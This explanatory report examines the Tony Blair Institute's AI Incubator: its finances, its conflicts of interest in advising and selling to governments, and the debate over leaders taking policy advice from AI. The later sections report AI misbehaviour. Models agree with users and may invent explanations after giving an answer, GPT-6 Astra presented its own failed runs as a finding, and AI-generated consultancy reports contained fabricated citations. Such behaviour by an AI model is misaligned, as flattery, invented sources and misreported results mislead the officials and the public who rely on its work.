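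But even if Ellison declined to fund the Incubator, as the sources say, his donations could still have helped pay for it indirectly. If he pays for advisers in Africa whom TBI would otherwise have paid from its fees, TBI can spend those fees on engineers. TBI would also probably not have built up such large reserves without him. Its surpluses in 2021 and 2022, the first two years of his large donations, came to $33.8 million, slightly more than all its reserves at the end of 2024.

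### Job cuts and high salaries

One former employee blamed the layoffs of late 2025 on TBI's move into technology. Other insiders complained about the leadership of Catherine Rimmer, the chief executive. Critics pointed to significant new spending on British projects, particularly technology, during the layoffs.

TBI may also have cut jobs because its spending had grown faster than its income. Its accounts show that expenses rose by 60 per cent in 2023, while turnover rose by 20 per cent. It said at the time that it was investing in staff, regional headquarters and new projects. It then ran two deficits, so it might have cut jobs even if it had never opened an Incubator. Both explanations could be true, because a new team is harder to afford when the budget is already tight.

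TBI's May 2026 statement about its organisational review concerned a later restructuring, and TBI did not say whether the earlier layoffs had the same cause.

The safest description of the layoffs is "dozens", because the available staff numbers don't give a reliable measure of the cuts. Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin put TBI's staff at more than 900 in September 2025, and a year later Amin and Geoghegan put it at over 700, but the second figure may come from the 2024 accounts, which give an average of 786. TBI's own numbers are also hard to reconcile. It had 874 employees at the end of 2023 and said in October 2024 that it had around 900 staff, yet its average for 2024 was well below both. It may have counted contractors in only some of these figures.

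The Incubator's salaries probably made the cuts harder to accept. Its top earners reportedly make £370,000 (about $500,000), though the reporters do not say how many people earn that much or whether the figure includes bonuses. But high pay was not new at TBI. Its best-paid director earned $400,000 in 2018, before Ellison's large donations, and its top earner received $1.26 million in 2023.

### How many customers would the Incubator need?

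The figures in this example are hypothetical, and none of the costs or prices comes from TBI. Suppose the Incubator has 30 staff who cost an average of £150,000 a year each, including pensions and employer's taxes:

30 × £150,000 = £4.5 million a year

If TBI charged each government £500,000 a year for a licence, nine customers would cover this:

9 × £500,000 = £4.5 million

The staff cost is plausible, since it is slightly below Wani's estimate for an engineer at i.AI. Two people each paid the reported top salary of £370,000 would use about a sixth of the budget.

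For TBI, £4.5 million (about $6.1 million) is a modest sum, less than 4 per cent of what it spent in 2024. With all its costs included, TBI spends about that much for every 30 employees, so laying off dozens of people could eventually free enough money, though it would have to make redundancy payments first. The sum would be enormous for most other think tanks. Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of the best-known in Britain, each had a yearly income of about £4.3 million.

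But nine customers would not be enough, because the sum covers only the people who build the product. TBI would also have to pay for computing, such as the cloud systems its engineers use for development and testing, and for people to find customers, negotiate contracts and answer security questions. If computing cost £500,000 a year and sales cost £1 million, the yearly total would rise to £6 million and TBI would need 12 customers.

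Each customer also brings its own costs. The language model's supplier charges for use, and somebody has to host the government's data and support its officials. If the model and hosting cost £50,000 per customer, and each customer needs one support worker at £150,000, only £300,000 of the licence fee is left to pay for everything else. The general formula is:

customers needed = fixed yearly costs ÷ (licence fee − yearly cost of serving one customer)

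| Costs included | Fixed yearly costs | Cost of serving each customer | Left from each £500,000 licence | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator staff only | £4.5m | None | £500,000 | 9 |
| Computing and sales added | £6m | None | £500,000 | 12 |
| Model use, hosting and one support worker added | £6m | £200,000 | £300,000 | 20 |
| The same with two support workers | £6m | £350,000 | £150,000 | 40 |

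The number of customers TBI needs depends heavily on how many support workers each one requires. With two per customer, TBI would need 40 governments to buy the product, about as many countries as it worked in at the end of 2024. TBI could charge for support separately, but each government would then pay much more than £500,000.

Coding agents could reduce the cost of development. If they allowed 15 people to do the work of 30, fixed costs would fall to £3.75 million, and TBI would need 13 customers, with one support worker each, to cover them. But competitors could use the same agents to cut their prices. If TBI had to halve its fee to £250,000, each customer would contribute only £50,000 after support costs, and TBI would need 75 customers to cover even the smaller team.

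TBI would also have to pay for the years before it had enough customers. Two years without sales, at £6 million a year, would cost £12 million (about $16 million), nearly half of TBI's reserves at the end of 2024. To recover that over the following five years, TBI would need another £2.4 million a year, or eight customers on top of the 20. A donor who paid for the early years would remove this problem, so Ellison's reported withdrawal matters even though the yearly cost looks small compared with TBI's turnover.

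TBI might not aim to break even on licences. A tool that loses money could still be worthwhile if it helped TBI win larger advisory contracts, or if a foundation paid for poor countries to use it. Subsidising the software for these reasons would be a reasonable choice for a not-for-profit, but it differs from the plan the insiders described, in which TBI would own the intellectual property and license it out.

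### What not-for-profit status allows

Being a "not-for-profit" does not stop TBI from selling software. British law has no single not-for-profit status. The term usually means that a company's articles, the rules that govern it, require it to spend any surplus on its stated purposes instead of paying it to its members. The company can still charge for its work, make a surplus and keep it for later, as TBI did in 2021 and 2022. It can also own intellectual property and sell licences for it. It may owe tax on its trading profits.

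Rules of this kind mainly restrict who can benefit. TBI could not pay Blair a dividend from the Incubator's profits or raise money by selling part of itself to investors. It could pay its engineers high salaries, but it could not give them shares, as technology companies often do to attract staff. The exact limits depend on TBI's articles and on any conditions donors have attached to their money.

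A subsidiary would avoid some of these limits. TBI could set up an ordinary company to own the software, sell some of its shares to investors and offer others to staff. TBI and the other shareholders would split the profits. TBI already files group accounts, which means it controls at least one other company, but it has not announced a subsidiary for the Incubator.

Charities face stricter rules than other not-for-profits, and TBI describes itself as a not-for-profit company, not a charity, so it probably has more freedom to trade. British charities can trade freely if the trade itself serves their charitable purpose, as when a charitable school charges fees, but they generally put other substantial trading into a subsidiary. Even under these rules, charities can build large technology businesses. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, an education charity, owned the company that makes the small, cheap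 Raspberry Pi computers. The company joined the London Stock Exchange in June 2024, and the foundation's group reduced its holding to 46.7 per cent. The foundation received £136 million from the sale of shares, according to Civil Society's *Income at tech education charity falls by £128m following restructure* (2026), and used the sale to create an endowment that helps to pay for its teaching work.

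That is roughly what TBI's leaders might hope for, but the foundation sold shares in a business that already had a popular product. The British Council, a charity that promotes British culture and the English language abroad, has fared worse. It gets most of its income from commercial activities, mainly English teaching and exams. When the pandemic hit that business, its income fell by 28 per cent in a year. According to Civil Society's *British Council at ‘high risk of insolvency’ as net losses mount* (2026), the Council has made net losses of £184 million since then, and its trustees have warned of a "high risk of insolvency". The Foreign Office has kept it going with a loan that now stands at £197 million. TBI has no government department behind it, so if the Incubator lost a lot of money, TBI would have to find a donor or make further cuts.

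## Who would buy the tools, and what conflicts of interest would follow?

Unnamed insiders cited by Geoghegan and colleagues say the most likely buyers are governments that TBI already advises, "particularly authoritarian Gulf states". This is plausible because TBI has worked in the Gulf for years and governments there can afford the software. But TBI would then be selling products to governments that rely on its advice about what they need.

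### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia is TBI's best-documented Gulf client. In July 2018 the Sunday Telegraph reported that TBI had agreed to help Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's effective ruler, with his modernisation programme. TBI had received $10 million that January for its work in the Middle East, according to The New Arab's *Tony Blair consultancy firm 'working with Saudi government'* (2018).

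That October, Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate. TBI kept advising the Saudi government and taking its money. The Irish Examiner's *Tony Blair’s institute has continued to receive Saudi Arabian money* reports that a TBI spokesman later said Blair thought this was "justified" despite the "terrible crime", and that no senior staff or board member had opposed the decision. The New Arab's *Tony Blair Institute kept taking Saudi government money* records that the spokesman also pointed out that Western countries had renewed their own engagement with the crown prince. TBI confirmed its continued work itself, which makes this better evidence than anything the insiders said about the Gulf. It suggests that a client's human rights record would not, on its own, stop TBI from selling it software.

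Less seems to be public about TBI's work for the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Blair interviewed Larry Ellison on stage at a government summit in Dubai in February 2025, which suggests good connections but doesn't show that there was a contract.

All three countries were pursuing their own AI plans in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, agreed to work with the Canadian developer Cohere on "sovereign" models, which a country can control itself. Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. The Emirates already has its own Falcon models, and in November both it and Qatar were deepening their AI cooperation with Washington, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

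Bahrain is relying more on its neighbours. In September its digital government agency agreed to exchange expertise with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, according to TradeArabia's *Bahrain's iGA seals agreement with Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority* (2026).

Gulf governments want AI and have money for it, but they have their own AI agencies and can deal directly with the companies that make the models. TBI's best chance of a sale there is probably a small tool for a ruler's own office, where its relationship with the leader matters most.

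An authoritarian government could also misuse the tools. A delivery dashboard would be of limited use for repression because it would mostly contain totals, such as the number of clinics finished. But fraud detection, which TBI also listed among its engineers' possible work, needs records about individuals, and a government could use those records to look for critics.

Ethiopia may be as likely an early user as any Gulf state. When Blair visited its AI institute in July 2026, he committed TBI to helping with the "development and deployment of AI-driven solutions", according to a state news agency report that allAfrica republished. The two organisations agreed to expand their cooperation. The report does not mention the Incubator or any sale. A donor would probably have to pay for the tools.

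### Would the tools reduce dependence on American suppliers?

Some governments might buy from TBI because they don't want to depend on American technology companies. TBI addressed this worry in its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). The United States has around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, and only 32 countries have any data centres built for AI.

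Blair argues in the foreword that the instinct to build everything at home is understandable but wrong, because it is too slow and expensive for most countries. TBI defines sovereignty as the ability to choose. It suggests that a government should decide, for each part of its AI system, whether to:

- control it, through ownership or legal authority, as with sensitive data
- steer it, through regulation, standards and the terms on which it buys
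- depend on someone else for it, preferably on terms it has negotiated.

The Tony Blair Institute calls the worst kind of dependence "taker dependence", in which a government adopts a foreign system whole and can barely modify, check or govern it. Its press release *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026) advised governments to spread their reliance across suppliers and avoid vendor lock-in.

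Like TBI, the international affairs think tank Chatham House concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can gain some control.

TBI goes further on applications, saying the most realistic choice is often a hybrid, in which a government adapts foreign tools to local needs and keeps control of its own data. This closely matches what the Incubator would sell. The advice may well be right, but TBI now has a commercial reason to give it.

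How much independence a government gained would depend on which model the tool used and where it ran. The table compares two ways of building the same dashboard.

| What might go wrong | American model reached over the internet | Open model on the government's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington or the model's supplier cuts off access | The tool stops until TBI connects another model | The tool keeps working |
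| An American court orders the supplier to hand over data | Cabinet papers could be exposed if the supplier keeps what it receives | The model's developer has no data to hand over |
| The supplier replaces the model | Answers may change at a time the government did not choose | The government decides when to upgrade |
| TBI abandons the product | The government needs the code and someone to maintain it | The same |

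A tool built on an American model would therefore do little for a government that fears losing access to American technology. An open model, which anyone can download and run, would help more, but it may be less capable, and the government would have to pay for servers and staff to run them. Politics may also restrict which model a government can use. The Emirates, for example, has accepted limits on its collaboration with China in exchange for American computing power, so it might not feel free to use a Chinese model.

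Even with an open model, the government would depend on TBI. TBI criticises technology companies in the sovereignty paper for selling "sovereignty as a service", which looks like control but deepens dependence. The same criticism would apply to TBI's own tools if customers could not leave with their data, the instructions given to the model and a working copy of the code. TBI is British, but its biggest donor founded one of America's largest software companies. A government that distrusts American technology for political reasons may not see TBI as much of an alternative.

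### How advising and selling conflict

Suppose a president's rural clinics are behind schedule and a TBI adviser works in the president's office. The conflict could affect the adviser's work at every stage:

1. The president asks the adviser what is wrong. The cause might be a shortage of money, a bad contractor or poor information.
2. The adviser recommends a remedy. Twenty more inspectors might do more good than a dashboard, but TBI earns nothing from inspectors.
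3. The government decides to buy a dashboard, and the adviser helps to write the requirements. Asking for "AI briefings for the leader" would favour TBI, while asking for a close fit with the ministry's existing software might favour Microsoft.
4. TBI bids for the contract. Its adviser already knows the budget and the president's tastes, and may have seen what rivals are offering.
5. A year later, the president asks whether the dashboard was worth the money. The person best placed to answer works for the organisation that sold it.

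An adviser who believes in AI and knows TBI's product better than any other could recommend it in good faith and still be mistaken.

The arrangement also has an advantage, because TBI's advisers know a government office from the inside, much as Palantir's engineers know their customers. But Palantir's customers know its engineers work for a software company, whereas governments turn to TBI for impartial advice.

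Other fields have faced the same problem, and the rules are strictest for auditors, who check companies' accounts. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids auditors to design or install financial information systems for the listed companies they audit. An auditor that did both could end up checking its own work, as TBI's adviser would in the fifth step.

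No comparable law stops management consultancies from recommending a type of software and then charging to install it. They manage these conflicts of interest mostly through the terms of each contract and internal barriers between teams. TBI's plan would be fairly normal by their standards, though consultancies are openly commercial, whereas TBI presents itself as a not-for-profit with a mission.

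Public procurement rules deal most directly with the third and fourth steps. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must look for conflicts of interest and reduce them. They must exclude a bidder if a conflict gives it an unfair advantage that can't be removed any other way. The World Bank generally bars a firm that has advised on a project from supplying the goods that result from its advice. So if TBI helped to design a bank-funded dashboard project in an African country, it could lose the right to bid to supply the dashboard.

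These rules would often not apply. A Gulf government that pays from its own budget has to follow only its own country's law, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had. Safeguards from TBI itself would therefore matter most for the buyers that insiders named.

### The precedent of Oracle

TBI has already been accused of mixing advice with sales for another company, Oracle. In September 2025, Geoghegan and colleagues published an investigation into Ellison's influence, based on 29 interviews with current and former TBI staff. One former employee described being pulled into "what felt a lot like tech sales and tech PR". Another said that Oracle staff scheduled meetings with TBI staff to "scope out opportunities". A third said that officials in Kenya had heard so many pitches for Oracle that they joked about "Uncle Larry".

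The reporters found that the two organisations had held joint retreats by 2023, and that one person, Awo Ablo, came to sit on both boards. TBI's financial documents show that it offered "tech-related support" to one in five of the countries it worked with in 2020 and to more than four in five in 2022. The pandemic could explain some of that growth, because governments suddenly needed vaccination records.

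Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who worked on Covid vaccine delivery in TBI's Africa team in 2022 and 2023, said under his own name that senior colleagues dismissed his concerns about unreliable electricity and weak cybersecurity. His account supports the claim that TBI was too enthusiastic about technology, a less serious charge than that it was selling for Oracle. Two other employees recalled that someone had removed sections about risks from their draft report.

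Some staff also worried about vendor lock-in. One said that Oracle's cloud services could be free at first and later leave governments "trapped". Rwanda, where TBI had worked for more than a decade, invited bids in 2021 for a cheaper system to replace its Oracle databases, complaining of the "very high cost" of support and licences. The tender shows that Oracle's software could become a burden, but not that TBI had recommended it.

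In its published work on the NHS, TBI found "good reasons" in August 2024 to build new digital health records on an existing Oracle system, and called Palantir's NHS platform "a controversial option". Both judgements are defensible, since Palantir's contract was controversial. But Oracle belongs to TBI's main donor, so it is hard for readers to separate analysis from interest. If TBI now sells software itself, it could be competing with Palantir the next time it assesses the company.

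TBI rejected the accusations. It said it was separate from Oracle, did not advocate for any technology provider's commercial interests, and stayed out of its clients' procurement. Benedict Macon-Cooney, then its chief policy strategist and now one of the Incubator's leaders, told the media there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". The reporters said there was no suggestion of illegality.

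Ring-fencing answers only part of the charge, because staff could still favour a donor's products. TBI's stronger defence was that governments chose their own suppliers and that it had no part in the purchase. TBI could not say this about its own tools, because it would be one of the bidders.

### TBI's access to the British government

TBI's access to ministers is easiest to trace in Britain, though insiders did not name Britain among the buyers. Dunton (2026) reported in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* that the Treasury had asked TBI, IBM and Faculty to advise on spreading AI across the public sector. James Murray, then the minister in charge of public spending, chaired the first meeting on 25 February. Laura Gilbert, the Incubator's other leader, reportedly attended for TBI.

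The panel's job included examining individual AI programmes and advising on the government's overall approach. Its work was to inform preparations for the next spending review, which sets departments' budgets. All three organisations could therefore influence spending on the kind of product they sell or hope to sell. Ministers need advice from people who have built such systems, but Gilbert was advising as a potential supplier as well as a former official.

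The panel's influence since then is unclear. In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, created an AI Taskforce to lead the adoption of AI in public services, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The announcement does not mention TBI or the Treasury's panel.

Several people have moved between TBI and the government:

| Person | Move | Source |
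|---|---|---|
| Laura Gilbert | From directing i.AI to TBI, by way of the Ellison Institute of Technology | Named in press reports and her own biography |
| Tom Westgarth | Worked in the technology department on the government's AI action plan while TBI paid his salary | The 2025 investigation |
| Kirsty Innes | From TBI to the think tank Labour Together, then to the technology department as a political adviser in September 2025 | The 2025 investigation |
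| Liam Wilkinson | From the technology department to TBI in April 2026 | Official record |

Wilkinson's move is the most relevant to the Incubator. He was the department's head of AI incubation, and TBI hired him as a principal applied AI engineer, the job title it had advertised in January. DSIT (2026) attached conditions to the move. Until the end of March 2027 he may not lobby the British government for TBI or its clients, or use his contacts there to win them business. He also must not use privileged information from his old job.

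These conditions let him build tools but not sell them to his former colleagues. However, a loose exception allows him to deal with the government on TBI's work "aligned with government policy". DSIT could have been stricter, since it imposed a two-year lobbying ban on another official who left for a technology company at about the same time.

TBI also hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and then seconded that person straight back to the same job, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. The outlet called this a potential loophole in the rules on lobbying former colleagues. A lobbying ban does little when the person works beside those colleagues every day. Secondments can help a government that cannot match private salaries, but this official was doing public work while employed by an organisation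 with its own interest in AI policy.

### Companies that pay TBI

TBI also has financial ties to other companies through its paid membership scheme, the Global Network for Change. Its members include Microsoft, Amazon, Uber, BP and AstraZeneca, according to internal documents that Amin and Geoghegan obtained in September 2026. TBI offered them a "greater role in shaping and informing the debates" that mattered to them.

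TBI planned 21 events at that month's Labour Party conference, with 14 ministers speaking. At one, the president of the software company ServiceNow was to introduce a conversation with the defence secretary. ServiceNow is a member of the network and has won several defence contracts. TBI disclosed that companies supported its events, but not that they belonged to the network. Bright (2026) separately reported in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference* that technology companies had sponsored panels they appeared on.

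Sue Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". A former employee said a colleague had told staff to be careful not to describe it that way. TBI denied doing anything improper. It compared the fees to ordinary event sponsorship and said it had a "rigorous independence policy" with members and sponsors.

Some members could be the Incubator's suppliers or competitors. TBI wanted engineers who knew Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's assistant already does some of what a policy tool would do. A government that asked TBI whether to buy from Microsoft would be consulting an organisation that takes Microsoft's money and may have a rival product.

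Official records do not always show what contact TBI has with ministers. *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (Corderoy and Geoghegan, 2026) found that the Ministry of Justice had removed a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then the justice secretary, from its public register. The ministry said the meeting was party-political and that it had listed it by mistake. A month after the meeting, the ministry quoted TBI in a press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons. There is no evidence that Blair and Mahmood discussed this, but outsiders cannot rule it out without a record.

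### What safeguards would help?

TBI's public assurances mostly concern other companies. Its independence policy covers network members and sponsors, and its promise of impartiality covers the choice between technology providers. Neither addresses cases where TBI is the provider. It is unclear whether TBI has separate rules for its AI products.

The simplest safeguard would be for TBI to tell clients in writing, before advising on any technology, that it sells a competing tool and which companies in the market fund TBI. This would take little effort, but a president who trusts the adviser may ignore the warning.

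Separating the advisers from the sales staff would do more. TBI could forbid advisers to pass clients' information to the sales team, and make sure that advisers' pay and promotion did not depend on sales. But both groups would still belong to one organisation with one chairman, and Blair himself advises leaders and, according to one former employee, sees the Incubator as his legacy.

The government could also hire someone independent of TBI to write the requirements, compare the bids and later test whether the tool worked. The contract for the tool could give the government the right to leave with its data and a usable copy of the software. Poorer governments might need a donor to pay for the independent help, and that donor should not also fund TBI.

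Under the strictest option, TBI would not sell the tools to any government it advises on technology. That would remove most of the conflict, but also most of TBI's commercial advantage, which comes from advising leaders.

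## Should political leaders take policy advice from AI tools?

Beeban Kidron, a critic of TBI's plan, objected to governments using AI to develop policy at all. She told Geoghegan and colleagues that political decision-making by "black-box technologies" is "antithetical to trust and democracy". Laura Gilbert, who helps to lead TBI's AI Incubator, argued in her November 2026 article that governments often make policy badly already, and that new tools could help them do it better.

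Kidron and the insiders are partly arguing about different things, because Kidron was talking about decisions and the insiders described tools that would advise the people who make them. But the difference may matter little if a busy leader approves whatever the tool suggests.

### Kidron's objection

Kidron said that people expect politicians to think through their policies, take responsibility for the consequences, and be open about their arguments and results. An AI tool could make each of these harder.

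A minister who has read only the conclusion of policy advice, without working through the reasons, will struggle to defend the policy in parliament or adapt it when circumstances change. Leaders have always relied on advice they could not have produced themselves, such as Treasury forecasts, but a prime minister can ask a Treasury official why a forecast changed and expect to hear the actual reasons. Gilbert has warned that a language model, by contrast, may make up its explanation after giving its answer.

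AI can't be held accountable for the consequences of its advice, because voters can remove a leader but not a model. Leaders who use AI are still responsible for their decisions, but they can blame the AI when those decisions go wrong. Politicians already blame consultants and officials, so the concern here is that AI could make an existing habit worse.

Kidron's demand for openness has support from Geoff Mulgan, who ran Blair's strategy unit in Downing Street and favours better evidence tools. He now wants governments to build shared "knowledge twins", which would combine data, research and practical experience. Mulgan (2026) writes in *Knowledge Twins* that when politicians promise results, citizens expect "to examine their homework". If a tool produced the proposal and an official wrote the justification afterwards, the published justification would not show how the proposal was reached.

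All of this assumes a democracy, but the buyers that insiders named were mainly authoritarian Gulf states, where leaders do not have to explain themselves to voters. A ruler surrounded by flatterers might get franker advice from a well-designed tool, but nobody outside the ruler's circle could check it.

The public may not share Kidron's view. In a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people in 11 countries, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity. The survey predates ChatGPT, and some of those supporters may only have been expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians.

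### Gilbert's case for AI

Gilbert accepts that teams sometimes make policy well, taking several months to test it against evidence and consult people who know the subject. At other times a minister or political adviser arrives with a firm opinion based on a misunderstanding, and nobody present has the standing or incentive to correct it. She writes that more than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" create a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. In almost every failure, she argues, nobody had asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws, and in particular nobody had put them to the people who had to carry out the policy.

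An AI adviser can search decades of research quickly, and it has no career to protect. But it also tends to agree with the user, a weakness that Downing Street's own data team tests for. Four people who want support for their idea may therefore get it. If they did not call a probation officer, they may also not think to ask the AI what one would say.

One of Gilbert's examples suits her argument well. In March 2022 the justice secretary opened a new prison, HMP Five Wells, where staff called prisoners "residents" as part of their approach to rehabilitation. The following month the ministry told prison staff across England and Wales to stop using the word. Government sources said such soft language had damaged public confidence, but Gilbert could find no polling on the question.

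There were also 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders. According to Gilbert, negative labels make other people more likely to expect reoffending, and prisoners who feel stigmatised are more likely to reoffend after release, but she found no study proving that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. A search tool could have shown the minister this research and its limits within minutes. The minister might still have banned the word for political reasons, but would have done so knowing the evidence.

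### Would AI have stopped Transforming Rehabilitation?

Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a 2014 payment-by-results probation reform for low- and medium-risk offenders in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice expected the contracts to cost £3.7 billion and to bring society £10.4 billion in net economic benefits over seven years. Instead, Gilbert writes, the number of repeat offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

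The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, is the source of most of these numbers but gives a more complicated picture:

- The 22 per cent rise covers 2011 to March 2017. Eight mainly private suppliers took over the 21 probation companies only in February 2015, so some of the rise may have come before the reform.
- The share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points over the same period. Only six of the 21 companies achieved statistically significant reductions across all groups of offenders.
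- Ending the contracts early accounted for at least £171 million of the £467 million. The other £296 million or so came from earlier changes to the contracts, which the ministry made to keep the companies afloat.
- The ministry expected to pay up to £2.3 billion in total, still well below the original £3.7 billion.

The reform still failed, and the watchdog concluded that the ministry had "set itself up to fail". Reoffending, the problem the reform was meant to solve, still costs around £18 billion a year according to Gilbert, or £20.9 billion according to a newer ministry estimate cited by the National Audit Office (2025).

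It is much less clear that an AI tool would have helped, because people had already asked the awkward questions. The Howard League, a prison reform charity, says that when the justice secretary, Chris Grayling, announced the plans, it warned they would set people up to fail. The Independent wrote that Grayling had ignored warnings about the consequences. Gilbert herself says the ministry went ahead over the objections of probation staff. She also mentions a warning from parliament's Public Accounts Committee, but that came in 2016, when the contracts were already running.

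Grayling ignored the objections, and he could also have ignored an AI model's summary of them all. Dan MacQuillan argues more broadly in *Public policymaking* that AI cannot address the structural problems that stop policy from changing.

The best evidence for Gilbert is a less famous mistake. The ministry wanted the companies to bear the risk of having too few offenders to supervise, but it modelled a fall of only 2 per cent. Two years into the contracts, volumes were between 16 and 48 per cent lower than expected. The companies had expected a combined profit of £269 million when they bid, but by March 2018 they faced losses of £294 million.

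The ministry apparently did not examine what would happen if volumes fell by 20 per cent. An AI tool that routinely tested every important assumption might have prompted that question, and officials could then have worked out the answer in an ordinary spreadsheet. The result would have been hard to dismiss as an interest group's complaint. AI would not have been a substitute for the pilots, though, which the ministry ended early because ministers had set tight deadlines.

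The analysis would also have had more effect if it had been published, because MPs could have used it to demand an answer before the ministry signed the contracts. A private warning to Grayling would only have added to those he already had.

### How well do language models do this work?

The research gives reasons both to use AI for policy analysis and to check its output. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI policy. The table draws on Leam's (2026) account of their study in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*.

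| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five human experts read the documents | The deepest analysis, including assumptions the texts never stated | Slow |
| An analyst works with a custom version of GPT-4 and a written protocol | 713 labelled points, each with a quotation, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes | Followed instructions inconsistently and sometimes produced spurious results |
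| A program sends every document to a GPT model | 473 labelled points and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine | The researchers had to decide how to merge the themes |
| A statistical model looks for words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to support them |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts noticed relationships that the texts only implied, and the AI models missed important context. Turobov and Coyle preferred the method in which an analyst works with the model, because it combined depth with coverage of the whole collection.

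Their most useful finding for a leader's office is that, in the supposedly automatic method, whoever wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine decided which themes remained. In a commercial tool, the supplier might write those rules, and the leader would see nine themes without knowing there had been others.

The models in that study date from 2024 and are now well out of date, but newer ones still make mistakes with evidence. PulseAugur's *AI models struggle with scientific literature synthesis, new study finds* summarises a test of five leading reasoning models on reviews of medical research, using a collection of more than 16,000 articles. None had an F1 score above 0.67 out of 1 when extracting data from papers.

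Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran the most recent tests. It gave leading models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and analysing data, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement.

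One mistake by GPT-6 Astra would be particularly dangerous in a briefing for a president. The model ran an experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An official who trusted the report would have been misled, and checking for invented sources would not have exposed the error, because the data were real.

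*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six newer models in November and that none met its standard for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues wrote in October that such output can be helpful, but that a person still has to find and fix each mistake.

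A leader's briefing should be at least as reliable as a research group's reports. But Epoch compared the models with specialists who had enough time to do the work well. In Gilbert's story, the alternative to using AI is a draft written by four tired men at midnight, and a draft that Epoch would send back might still be better than theirs. Models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped one charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

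British officials are already trying such tools. Nesta, an innovation charity, has built one called Policy Atlas, which finds and summarises policy research from around the world. Its pilots included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care (Kanders, 2026, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*). Nesta studied how they used it and interviewed some of them, which helps show what officials want from AI but not whether its answers are right.

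None of these studies tested whether leaders make better decisions with an AI tool than without one, the question that matters most to Kidron and Gilbert. This would be hard to test because researchers can't observe the same government making the same decisions both with and without the tool.

### Invented references in government reports

Two governments have already paid for reports containing errors of this kind. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 ($290,000) for a report on its welfare compliance system, which it published in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the problems. The department published a corrected version in October, and Deloitte agreed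 to refund part of its fee.

The OECD's *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Deloitte said the main findings had not changed. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, attributes the errors to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte's defence is not very reassuring, because if the findings survived the loss of their references, they cannot have depended on them.

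The second case came to light the next month. A health report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, dated May 2025, also appeared to cite research that did not exist. The report cost just under C$1.6 million. When Fortune (2025) wrote about it in late November, it was still on the government's website and the province had not publicly addressed the problem.

Newer models may invent fewer references, and software can easily check whether a paper exists. A leader's office should worry more about how the Australian errors came to light. Deloitte and the department both had the chance to check the report, but it was Rudge, an outside expert, who noticed the errors. Rudge could read the report because the department had published it, whereas a confidential note to a president would never reach an outside expert.

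### Four different jobs

Whether a leader should use AI depends on the task. The examples in the table are based on a hypothetical tool for a justice minister planning a probation reform.

| Job | Example | How someone could check it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence | What has research found about paying probation companies by results? | Read the studies it cites | It leaves out an important study |
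| Tracking delivery | Is each company supervising as many offenders as expected? | Compare the figures with the original records | The figures are late or wrong |
| Proposing options | How else could the ministry reduce reoffending? | Cost the options, consult staff and run a pilot | The list looks complete, so nobody looks for a better idea |
| Choosing between options | Should the ministry spend more on housing or on supervision? | Evidence can inform the choice but cannot settle it | The minister adopts priorities that nobody chose |

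Gilbert's case is strongest for using AI to summarise evidence, particularly when leaders would otherwise have none. Kidron's objection is weak for both summarising evidence and tracking delivery. A leader who reads an accurate summary can still do all the thinking, and a minister who receives reliable monthly figures may find it harder to hide failure.

Kidron's argument is strongest on who should choose between policies. Housing and supervision may help different people, and voters gave the minister the job of deciding whose needs come first. That decision would still belong to the minister even if a more capable model could better predict the effects of each choice.

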